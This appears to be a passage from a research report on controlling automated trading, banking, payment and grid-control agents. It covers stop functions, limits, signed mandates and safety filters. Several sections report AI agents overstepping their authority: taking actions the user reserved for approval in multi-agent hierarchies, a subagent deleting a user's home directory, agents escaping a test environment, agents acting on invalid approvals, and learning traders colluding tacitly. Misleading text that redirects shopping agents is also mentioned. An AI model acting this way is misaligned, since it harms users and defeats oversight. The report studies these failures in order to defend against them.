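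A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold a net $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

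Several controls could have prevented the failure or reduced the loss:

- Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router.
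- The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but going over the limit did not block further orders.
- Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While the router kept trading, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

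Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have triggered in under a second, and a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million with the $100 million limit.

### Rule 15c3-5: limits before an order reaches the market

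SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required Knight to have such a block. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of its requirements took effect in July 2011. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the rule in July 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a securities market. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for a customer or the firm, orders outside appropriate price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. The firm must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief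 executive must certify them.

The firm chooses the thresholds, and they work only under certain conditions. Every order has to pass through the check. The check also has to count orders that are still waiting in the market, so it should accept a new order only if

filled position + waiting orders + new order ≤ limit.

A position limit has to count orders that are still waiting to be filled, which Knight's limits for its trading groups did not do. If several agents share one limit, the check also has to reserve capacity as it approves each order. Suppose two agents share a $10 million limit and have used $8 million. If both check the total at the same time and then each sends a $2 million order, they end up at $12 million, even though either order alone would have fit within the limit. When these conditions are met, the limit caps the size of a position but not the loss, because prices can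 still move after the firm reaches its limit.

Rule 15c3-5 would probably not have limited the Flash Crash. It covers securities, while the E-mini is a futures contract regulated by the CFTC. Even an equivalent rule for futures would probably not have blocked the order, because the fund company intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts and could afford to.

### Price bands and trading halts

Exchanges can also limit trading across the whole market. Since 2013, American share markets have used a system called limit up–limit down, which blocks trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Trading in all stocks stops if the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of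 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

These rules would have limited the Flash Crash considerably. The bands would have blocked the trades at 60% below the earlier price. The S&P 500 also fell more than 8% below its previous close. That would trigger the first market-wide halt under current rules, but the halts in force in 2010 required larger falls.

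Price bands that trigger trading pauses would have helped Knight much less. During the 45 minutes, prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight made over half of the trades. A pause might have stopped some of those moves, but a price can drift 10% over 45 minutes and stay inside a band that moves with the five-minute average. Knight could also have built up huge positions in stocks whose prices hardly moved.

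Halts also have drawbacks. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Longer pauses can break the links between markets. On 24 August 2015, limit up–limit down paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Many of these securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade some of its shares.

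### RTS 6: testing and the stop function

Since January 2018, the EU has regulated the trading programs themselves under technical standards called RTS 6, which cover a program's whole life (European Commission, 2016). A firm must test a program in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of orders, on the program's positions, and on the number of instruments it may trade and exchanges it may trade on.

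A designated person also reviews every material change to the live system, and the firm records who made and approved it. Such a review might well have caught the server that Knight missed if the reviewer had checked what was installed on each machine. A reviewer who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the old code that remained.

RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must know which program and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because its router would have sent new ones. A firm also has to be able to switch the program off, which RTS 6 requires where necessary in stressed markets, but neither step reverses completed trades.

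The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to assess its systems once a year, including programs bought from others, and to write a validation report that its internal auditors check. As part of the assessment, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. A self-assessment template from the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, has headings for checks before trading, real-time monitoring and checks after trading.

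Knight reviewed its controls, but neither its initial assessment nor its later periodic reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The initial assessment, which began before Rule 15c3-5 took effect, mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. A yearly review at any firm can overlook a similar gap if nobody asks which controls are missing.

| Control | The Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
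|---|---|---|
| Order and capital limits (Rule 15c3-5) | Little effect: the sale was intended and affordable | Would have stopped the router within seconds or minutes, depending on the threshold |
| Price bands and trading halts | Would have blocked the most extreme prices and paused the fall | Partial: only in stocks whose prices moved quickly |
| Testing and review of changes (RTS 6) | Little effect: the program worked as designed | Could have caught the missed server or the broken counter |
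| Stop function (RTS 6) | Could have ended the sale, if someone had decided to | Would have reduced the loss, if it also switched off the router |
| Yearly self-assessment (RTS 6) | Little effect: it covers one firm at a time | Could have found the missing controls, if it looked for them |

The requirement in RTS 6 most relevant to the Flash Crash is that firms ensure a program "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". A firm can test its program on old market data, but the other traders in that data will not react to what the program does. It can also simulate those traders, but the result then depends on how well it has guessed their behaviour.

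### Many firms within their limits

Suppose 100 firms may each sell up to $50 million of a contract. If they all sell the maximum at once, they sell $5 billion without any firm breaking its limit, which is more than the fund company sold in 2010. Intermediaries were willing to hold 6,000 contracts that day, worth about $330 million, so seven firms selling at their limits would have exceeded that capacity.

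Tighter limits are impractical. To keep the total below $330 million, each of the 100 firms could sell only $3.3 million, even on days when most of the others were buying. An exchange sees all the orders in its own market, so a market-wide halt can respond to the total in a way that limits on individual firms cannot. But a halt reacts only to sharp price movements, so it does not stop coordinated behaviour that leaves prices stable.

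### Learning traders that collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied such behaviour in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few informed traders know something about an asset's true value. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker adjusts the price according to the orders it receives. Each informed trader uses Q-learning, a method that continually updates its estimate of the profit from each possible action and gradually favours the actions that have earned the most. The traders cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

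They still learned to trade less aggressively on their information than competition would lead them to, and earned more as a result. A simplified example shows why this pays. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1:

| What the traders do | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
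| Hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 3,000 and 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders earn more if both limit their buying, but each is tempted to buy more. When both limit their buying, the price reflects only half of what they know, instead of two thirds, so other investors trade at less accurate prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji measure collusion as the traders' gain over the competitive profit, divided by the gain from perfect cooperation. In this example, an average profit of $17,000 would score 0.5.

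Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which the trading algorithms came to hold back, which they call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The first occurred when there was little random trading. The algorithms could then tell from the price whether one of them had bought too much, and the others responded by trading aggressively for a while. The threat of this response made restraint profitable. The second occurred when there was a lot of random trading, which made the price too noisy for that to work. Instead, because the algorithms all learned in the same biased way, they all abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never returned to them.

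Hard limits would not detect either kind of collusion, because colluding traders place smaller orders than competing ones. Regulators enforcing competition law usually look for an agreement, but a search of the firms' messages would find none.

However, the experiments are much simpler than a real market. Q-learning needs an enormous number of rounds in a stable environment, while real markets keep changing and firms retrain or replace their programs. New competitors could enter and take the profits that the colluding traders leave behind. The timid outcome also depends on traders learning in similar ways, which may be realistic if many firms buy from the same few suppliers. I think the results are good evidence that collusion without communication is possible, but they cannot show how common it is.

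### Herding among language-model traders

Traders herd when they follow what others do instead of relying on their own information. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic laboratory herding experiment with language models in place of people in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Each trader receives a private but unreliable hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models followed their own hints more than the human participants had and herded less. But models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd in cases where herding was rational.

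*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning and colleagues, 2025) also found that models behaved more like textbook traders than people do. In simulated markets, the models priced an asset near its underlying value and produced only small bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated exchange where models acted as value investors, followers of price trends or market makers. The models kept to the strategies in their prompts even when this lost money, and he warns that similar prompts could lead many traders to act alike.

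These results are reassuring about traders copying one another, but less so about traders acting on the same advice. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own hint, but in a real market a hundred firms might ask the same model about the same news story and get the same answer. They would then trade the same way without watching one another.

Correlation between traders matters a great deal, as it did for medical checkers. If 100 traders each independently buy or sell one contract at random, the difference between purchases and sales has a standard deviation of 10. If their decisions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to √(100 × (1 + 99 × 0.3)), or about 55. The market then has to absorb a typical imbalance more than five times as large, even though no trader has become less accurate or traded more.

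The experiments have limited value as forecasts because the models had no real money at stake and newer models may behave differently. The models may also have been trained on published accounts of the classic experiments, so they could partly be repeating the known right answer. Firms would give their agents different data and instructions, which should make the agents' trades less correlated. Supervisors could measure this correlation directly by giving several firms' agents the same invented news and comparing the trades they propose.

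### Stop controls for banks' AI agents

Banks are now applying similar controls to agents outside trading. Jones (2026), in *Citi wins string of patents to police AI agents*, reports that Citi obtained 33 American patents in 2026 for methods of testing, routing, monitoring and stopping AI agents, six of them through a paid fast track. RTS 6 has closely related requirements for testing before deployment, real-time monitoring and a stop function. The patents show that Citi considers the methods worth owning, but not that the methods work or that the bank uses all of them.

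Gil (2026), in *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own*, relays a Reuters report that several large and midsize US banks have tightened controls since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July. Some limit how long an agent can run and which sensitive information it can reach. Banks have to choose these limits themselves because the federal model risk guidance excludes agents.

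A time limit alone is weak protection against a fast agent. At Knight's average pace, a ten-minute limit would still have allowed positions of about $1.5 billion. Limiting what an agent can do in that time is better, but harder outside trading. An order has a price and a size, and a payment has an amount, but changing a customer's address or deleting a file has no comparable number. A bank can cap how many records an agent changes in an hour, but the number of changes may not reflect how much harm they do.

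Staff may also not know when to stop an agent. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an unexpected action an agent takes to reach its assigned goal can be hard to spot as it happens, and that the problems can compound if the agent keeps working. Knight's staff at least saw a huge position building up, but an agent that gives itself wider access to complete a task may trigger no alarm unless the bank has set a hard limit on that access which the agent cannot change.

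Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. If it has closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one, a stop leaves the customer with no account. Trading firms have the same problem when they stop a program that has bought one asset but not yet sold another to offset the risk. A bank therefore needs a procedure for finishing or reversing interrupted tasks, and it should test that procedure along with the stop function.

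## Payment agents and signed authority

A bank can cap the payments its own agent makes, because it runs both the agent and the software that enforces the cap. A shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has the harder task of finding out whom the agent acts for and what that person allowed it to do. Card companies designed online payment for a person who clicks "buy" on a website, and the click serves as evidence of consent. If an agent places the order, the shop lacks that evidence when the cardholder disputes the charge.

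An agent that buys something uses delegated authority, which is permission to act for someone else within limits that person has set. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says two verifiable identities are needed, one for the person and one for the agent. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange loans or invest, rather than only give information.

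Most proposed solutions rely on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key, which anyone may see. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. For a long document, software can sign the document's hash, a short value computed from the text that changes whenever the text does.

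### Buying shoes for at most $120

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed documents called mandates to authorise agents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. According to the software vendor FARIGATE, the "intent" and "cart" mandates described in older articles belong to version 0.1.

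Suppose a buyer asks her shopping agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes once they cost $120 or less, without asking her again.

1. The agent repeats the request back to her and drafts two open mandates. She reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
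2. Ten days later a shop offers the shoes for $112. It sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
3. The agent writes two closed mandates that contain the hash of this checkout, and signs them with its own key.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the buyer's card. The wallet checks the signatures and the limit, then releases a payment credential for this purchase.
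5. The agent gives the shop the credential and the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the shoes meet the buyer's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this checkout.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which the buyer or the shop can use in a dispute.

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it covers here | Who checks it |
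|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The buyer | This model in her size | The shop |
| Open payment | The buyer | At most $120 from this card, until an expiry date | The wallet, the card network and the processor |
| Closed checkout | The agent | This checkout from this shop | The shop |
| Closed payment | The agent | $112 for this checkout | The wallet, the card network and the processor |

If the buyer is available at the final checkout, she can approve it herself, and the agent doesn't need the open mandates. A shop that is unsure what she wants can also require her to come back and confirm.

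AP2 requires every check to run in fixed code, even at a shop that uses a language model elsewhere. If the agent tries to buy a $135 pair, the wallet blocks the purchase, whatever reasons the agent gives. The clinic's prescription gate also provided a guarantee that did not depend on the language model.

Two details weaken that guarantee. First, AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, because it could otherwise buy several pairs of shoes with one permission. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the component that other parties have the least reason to trust. If a faulty agent orders the shoes from two shops for $112 and $118, each shop receives one valid order. The wallet can stop the second purchase only if it keeps its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

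Second, a shop may accept a signature from an approved agent company instead of the buyer's. The company then vouches for her consent, which is weaker evidence than her own signature if she disputes the purchase with that company.

AP2 recommends an expiry date that gives the agent only as long as it needs to finish the task. With a longer period, the agent might still buy the shoes weeks after she had found a pair elsewhere.

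### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for an earlier step, when an agent first arrives at a shop's website. Many shops block automated visitors because some bots copy prices or test stolen cards. Under Visa's protocol, the agent signs its requests, and the shop looks up the agent's public key in a directory of agents that Visa has approved. Each signature expires within minutes and covers the shop's address, so a thief who copies it can't use it at another shop. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise the customer and her card.

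The shop learns from this that Visa has approved the agent, but not that the buyer set a limit of $120. Something else has to enforce the limit, such as conditions attached to the card credential. With AP2 the shop gets the buyer's conditions, but a valid mandate doesn't show that anyone has vetted the agent, so a shop could sensibly use both systems.

Neither protocol seems to be in wide use. AP2 works inside a shopping standard such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets agents browse and order from many shops in the same way. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that only 26 sites had adopted UCP. UCP treats AP2 mandates as an optional extension, so even fewer sites may accept them. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, but that figure covers its whole agent programme.

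The standards are also still changing. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect the competing systems, and *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. EMVCo, the body behind the chip card standards, is working on a way for everyone involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026).

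### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the buyer wanted shoes for muddy trails, the agent proposed a road-running model, and she approved it after a quick look. Every mandate would still be valid. The signatures prove that someone with her key approved this model, that her agent accepted this checkout, and that nobody altered the price afterwards. They don't prove that the agent understood her, that it read honest reviews, or that no other shop had the shoes for $95. AP2 leaves developers to decide how an agent works out what its user wants.

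Tests of shopping agents have found weaknesses in how they read and choose between offers. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an agent built on AP2 and found that misleading text could change which products it ranked first and make it reveal private data. The test predates version 0.2, but the newer signatures would not prevent either failure, since both happen while the agent is reading and choosing. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a seller's response speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as its quality. AP2 would not catch this bias, because an agent that took the first offer of $118 would still pass every check.

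A mandate still limits the damage. A misled agent can waste up to $120 at the wrong shop, but it can't empty the account, as long as the wallet enforces the limit and prevents reuse. This limit is probably enough for a pair of shoes, but it's much less reassuring for a company whose purchasing agent has a mandate for $2 million.

### How authority gets lost between agents

AP2 does not yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. Suppose the buyer tells a lead agent to find the shoes and fill the basket, but not to pay until she has seen them. The lead agent tells a second agent, "Get these shoes in size 42, up to $120." The second agent pays. It has followed its instructions, but the lead agent dropped the buyer's restriction when it reworded the request.

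Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, health care and law. Each task combined required work with actions that the user had reserved for her own approval. In one, the agents had to check a company's pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but not issue it. The tools for the reserved actions were available, and there was no attacker. Averaged over five language models, the results were:

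| How the agents were organised | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two to eight equal agents | 0.6–0.8% | 85.7–87.0% |
| Supervisor with workers | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels of supervisors | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised completion by only half a point but increased unauthorised actions by 8 points. Eight agents of equal rank did no worse than two, so the number of agents was not the cause. But deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not account for the whole increase in unauthorised actions.

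More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Whether the loss did harm depended on the worker model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, but all-Sol teams rarely took a reserved action, even in hierarchies (1.0%). When Sol led workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate in hierarchies rose to 24.9%. All-Nano hierarchies had a rate of about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than teams of either model alone. Companies have a reason to build mixed teams, because cheap workers make large hierarchies affordable.

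Xu and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a separate agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for each tool, and a checker compared every action with those rules. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. In the second, agents passed the rules along with the task, and each agent could only keep or tighten them. No unauthorised actions got through, but the agents made the rules so strict that up to 54.5% of the required calls were blocked, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 points.

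The first defence resembles AP2, where the shop and the wallet check the conditions that the buyer signed, whatever the agents told one another. AP2 is stricter in one respect, because the buyer approves the conditions herself, while in the experiment a language model turned her request into rules that nobody checked. The experiment also approved every request for confirmation automatically, so a real user might have stopped some of the remaining violations. According to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*, a white paper from Singapore's financial regulator also proposes checks at the moment an agent acts.

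The tasks were invented, but Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent with full access to the files, which the request had never authorised.

### Valid proof of a false claim

Checking every action against the original permission works only if the facts behind the permission are true. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (October 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues use the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent may pass on a message that the claim is approved, a second may be entitled to sign approvals, and a third may ask the payment tool to pay. The study tested these three roles separately.

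In one experiment with 48 tasks, agents received approvals with invalid proof. GPT-5.4 still requested the action in 0.8% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in none, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. No action went through, because fixed code in the tool rejected every invalid proof. This result follows from the tool's design, so it isn't evidence about the models. A bank with such a tool could tolerate an agent that often requests payments without valid approval, provided that every payment has to pass through the tool.

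The tool could not detect a false claim with valid signatures. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. The cut is one if any single manager can approve expenses, and two if two of three managers must approve them. In 80 tasks with Llama, false claims always led to an action when the attacker controlled enough signers to meet the cut, and never did when the attacker controlled fewer. Only Llama qualified for this experiment, partly because of how it had behaved in a pilot, so the result confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about other models.

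If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each manager's key, independently, a single-signer rule fails 1% of the time. A two-of-three rule fails with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The improvement disappears if all three keys are stored on the same server, or if all three signers are agents that run on the same model and accept the same false document. Requiring more signatures can also block legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of the true claims.

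Signatures also made the agents rely more on claims, whether or not the claims were true. In a smaller experiment, Claude chose the action 33 to 42 points more often when it had evidence that an authorised party had signed a false claim, and the effect was similar for true claims. The signatures did not help the agents tell true claims from false ones, because the messages were identical in both cases. An agent that pays an expense therefore needs access to the expense records as well as a signed message about them.

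### Capability, access and intended authority

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes between an agent's capability, access and intended authority in its chapter on authority. Capability is what the agent can do, access is what it can reach, and intended authority is what its owner meant it to do. In the July incident, the coding agent could delete files and had access to the whole home directory, but its user had intended it to work in one folder. The incident was possible because the agent's access was much wider than its intended authority.

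The paper examines a firm's controls in four areas:

- Speed: whether the firm can close a weakness before an attacker uses it.
- Reach: whether it knows which technology it shares with others, including through its suppliers' suppliers.
- Authority: whether it controls the outcomes it intended as well as the individual actions it permits.
- Trust: whether, after an incident, it can recover with confidence in its identities, data and transaction records.

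The point about outcomes matters because permitted actions can be harmful in combination. Suppose a company lets an agent update suppliers' bank details and pay their invoices. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but an agent with both can send money to any account. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time would miss this. The paper is meant for discussion and imposes no requirements on firms.

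The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how dangerous existing permissions can be. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Someone who controls a tool inside a company can send requests from a known source with valid permissions, without forging a signature or inventing an identity. A check of identity and permission alone will pass those requests.

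The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. The hijacked tool belonged to Binance, and in his view the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". If he is right, most of the defence is ordinary security, such as training staff to recognise false recruiters. But a company also has to assume that an attacker may one day control any of its internal agents, and give each agent only the access its task needs. Large transfers should require approval from a person or system that the agent cannot influence, which raises the authority cut to at least two. A stop function would help only if someone noticed the theft in time.

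### Ledgers and registries of agents

Some developers want to record agents' identities and permissions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can quietly rewrite it. This could help agents from firms with no common authority deal with one another. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists identities, credentials, permissions, task commitments and payments among the things such a ledger can hold. It can also hold reputations based on past conduct.

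According to the survey, a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent reasoned correctly or whether the information it used was true. Suppose a testing company certifies a payment agent and signs an entry in the registry. Two months later, the agent's supplier replaces the language model. The entry is still authentic and unaltered, but it describes the earlier version of the agent. A shop that relies on the registry needs to know which version the company tested, and someone has to withdraw the entry when that version changes.

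## Voltage control by many learning agents

A solar inverter cannot enforce a voltage limit the way a digital wallet, which handles the whole payment, can enforce a $120 limit. The voltage in one house also depends on what the neighbours' solar panels, batteries and car chargers are doing. Researchers have proposed having a learning agent control each device, with a safety filter that changes or blocks any action that would break a constraint.

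### Why rooftop solar raises the voltage

A distribution network carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses, usually along lines that branch like a tree. Engineers call each connection point a bus. When power flows only from the substation to the customers, the voltage falls along the line. When houses export solar power at midday, the flow reverses and the voltage rises towards the far end. In the evening, heavy demand lowers it again. Batteries and car chargers also cause voltage swings.

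Older equipment for correcting voltage, such as adjustable transformers, is often at the substation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that this equipment may do little for the far end of a line. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid are better placed. An inverter can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. This power flows back and forth between a device and the grid but delivers no net energy.

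An inverter with capacity s that is producing p of ordinary (active) power can supply or absorb at most √(s² − p²) of reactive power. With a capacity of 5 and an output of 4, the limit is 3. At full output the limit is zero, so a solar inverter can help least with voltage control when the sun is strongest, unless its owner bought a larger inverter than the panels need or accepts lower output.

A central computer could gather every measurement and calculate the best setting for every device. Wang and colleagues treat this method, called optimal power flow, as the performance benchmark, but it needs an accurate model of the grid and is too slow for rapid changes. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2020) adds that grid models are often inaccurate or incomplete, and that a system of several controllers keeps working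 better when one controller or communication link fails. Owners may also want to keep control of their own batteries.

The simplest local method is droop control, a fixed rule by which an inverter absorbs more reactive power as its own voltage rises. It needs no communication but ignores the rest of the network. Learning agents are meant to come closer to the central solution while acting on local information.

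### The requirement as a formula

Engineers usually divide a voltage by its nominal value, so that 1.00 means exactly nominal. A common requirement allows a deviation of 5%:

0.95 ≤ Vᵢ(t) ≤ 1.05 for every bus i at every time t.

On a 230-volt network, the allowed range is 218.5 to 241.5 volts. The voltage must stay within it at "every bus at every time", which is much stricter than requiring a good average.

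To check an action in advance, a controller needs to know how it will change the voltages. For a line from bus n to bus m, with resistance R and reactance X (the line's opposition to changes in the current), the standard equation is

Vₘ² = Vₙ² − 2(RP + XQ) + (R² + X²)I²,

where P and Q are the active and reactive power entering the line at n, and I is the current. The last term is small and comes from the line's own losses. Leaving out the losses, and using the fact that V² changes about twice as fast as V when V is near 1, gives Vₘ ≈ Vₙ − (RP + XQ). Adding up the lines between the substation and bus i then gives

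Vᵢ ≈ V₀ + Σⱼ (Rᵢⱼpⱼ + Xᵢⱼqⱼ).

Here V₀ is the voltage at the substation, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the active and reactive power that bus j injects, with negative values for consumption. Rᵢⱼ and Xᵢⱼ are the total resistance and reactance of the lines that buses i and j share on their way to the substation. If Rᵢⱼ is 0.1 and Xᵢⱼ is 0.05, injecting 0.4 units of active power at j raises the voltage at i by 0.04, and absorbing 0.2 units of reactive power there lowers it by 0.01.

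With the substation at 1.00, this approximation slightly overestimates every voltage, so it can report a breach of the upper limit that would not occur or miss a real breach of the lower one. It also shows that every injection on a shared line affects the voltage of every bus that uses that line, so agents cannot control their own voltages separately.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called the reward after each one. Over millions of attempts, it adjusts its formula towards actions that earn more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, so each must also adapt as the others change their behaviour. Developers often give the training software data from the whole network, but each finished agent acts on partial information.

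Wang and colleagues made each solar inverter an agent. Every few minutes of simulated time, each agent uses measurements from its part of the network to choose what fraction of its available reactive power to inject or absorb. All agents share one reward, which falls when voltages move away from nominal and when the inverters use a lot of reactive power. The voltage requirement enters training only as a penalty in this reward.

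The agents also get little practice with voltage violations, the situations that matter most. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) notes that moderate actions rarely cause a violation under normal conditions, and that one household alone can do little about a violation.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Training maximises an average, which can hide rare violations. Suppose a way of running the inverters saves €1 of losses at every step but causes a violation once in 1,000 steps. If the penalty is €500, violations cost an average of €0.50 a step, which is less than the saving, so the agents learn to run the inverters this way. A penalty above €1,000 would teach them to avoid it, but only if training contains enough violations for the agents to estimate how often they happen.

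Some methods adjust the penalty automatically. After each round of training they update it to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − c)),

where λ is the penalty, C is the observed cost of violations, c is the permitted cost and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises as long as the agents violate too much. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, use a version of this method, and their constraint is explicitly on an expected total. Agents can meet it on average and still violate the limits on a particular afternoon.

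Qu and colleagues also show that the requirement is difficult to turn into a score. A penalty of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise matches the requirement, but on a large network it gives the agents too little to learn from, because a slight improvement leaves the penalty unchanged. The average distance from nominal voltage gives them more to learn from, but it can be small even when a bus is outside the limits.

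Setting the limit on safety violations to zero may not eliminate them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent to schedule 54 generators on a simulated network with 118 buses in *PowerZooJax*, a set of power system tasks. With no safety term in its reward, the agent overloaded power lines in 36% of steps. With an automatically adjusted penalty and a violation limit of zero, it still overloaded them in 6% of steps, and its schedule cost £3.50 million a day instead of £1.58 million. When the researchers reduced the lines' capacity by 15%, the overload rate rose to 16%. Al-Refai and colleagues found the same weakness in all four engineering fields they surveyed, with no guarantee of safety once conditions differ from those in training.

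### Filtering the agents' actions

A safety filter leaves the agents' training as it is and corrects their actions before the devices carry them out. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, collect all the agents' proposed actions in a list, a, and replace it with the nearest list, a′, whose predicted voltages are within the limits. With limits of 5%, the filter solves

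minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to 0.95 ≤ fᵢ(o, a′) ≤ 1.05 for every bus i.

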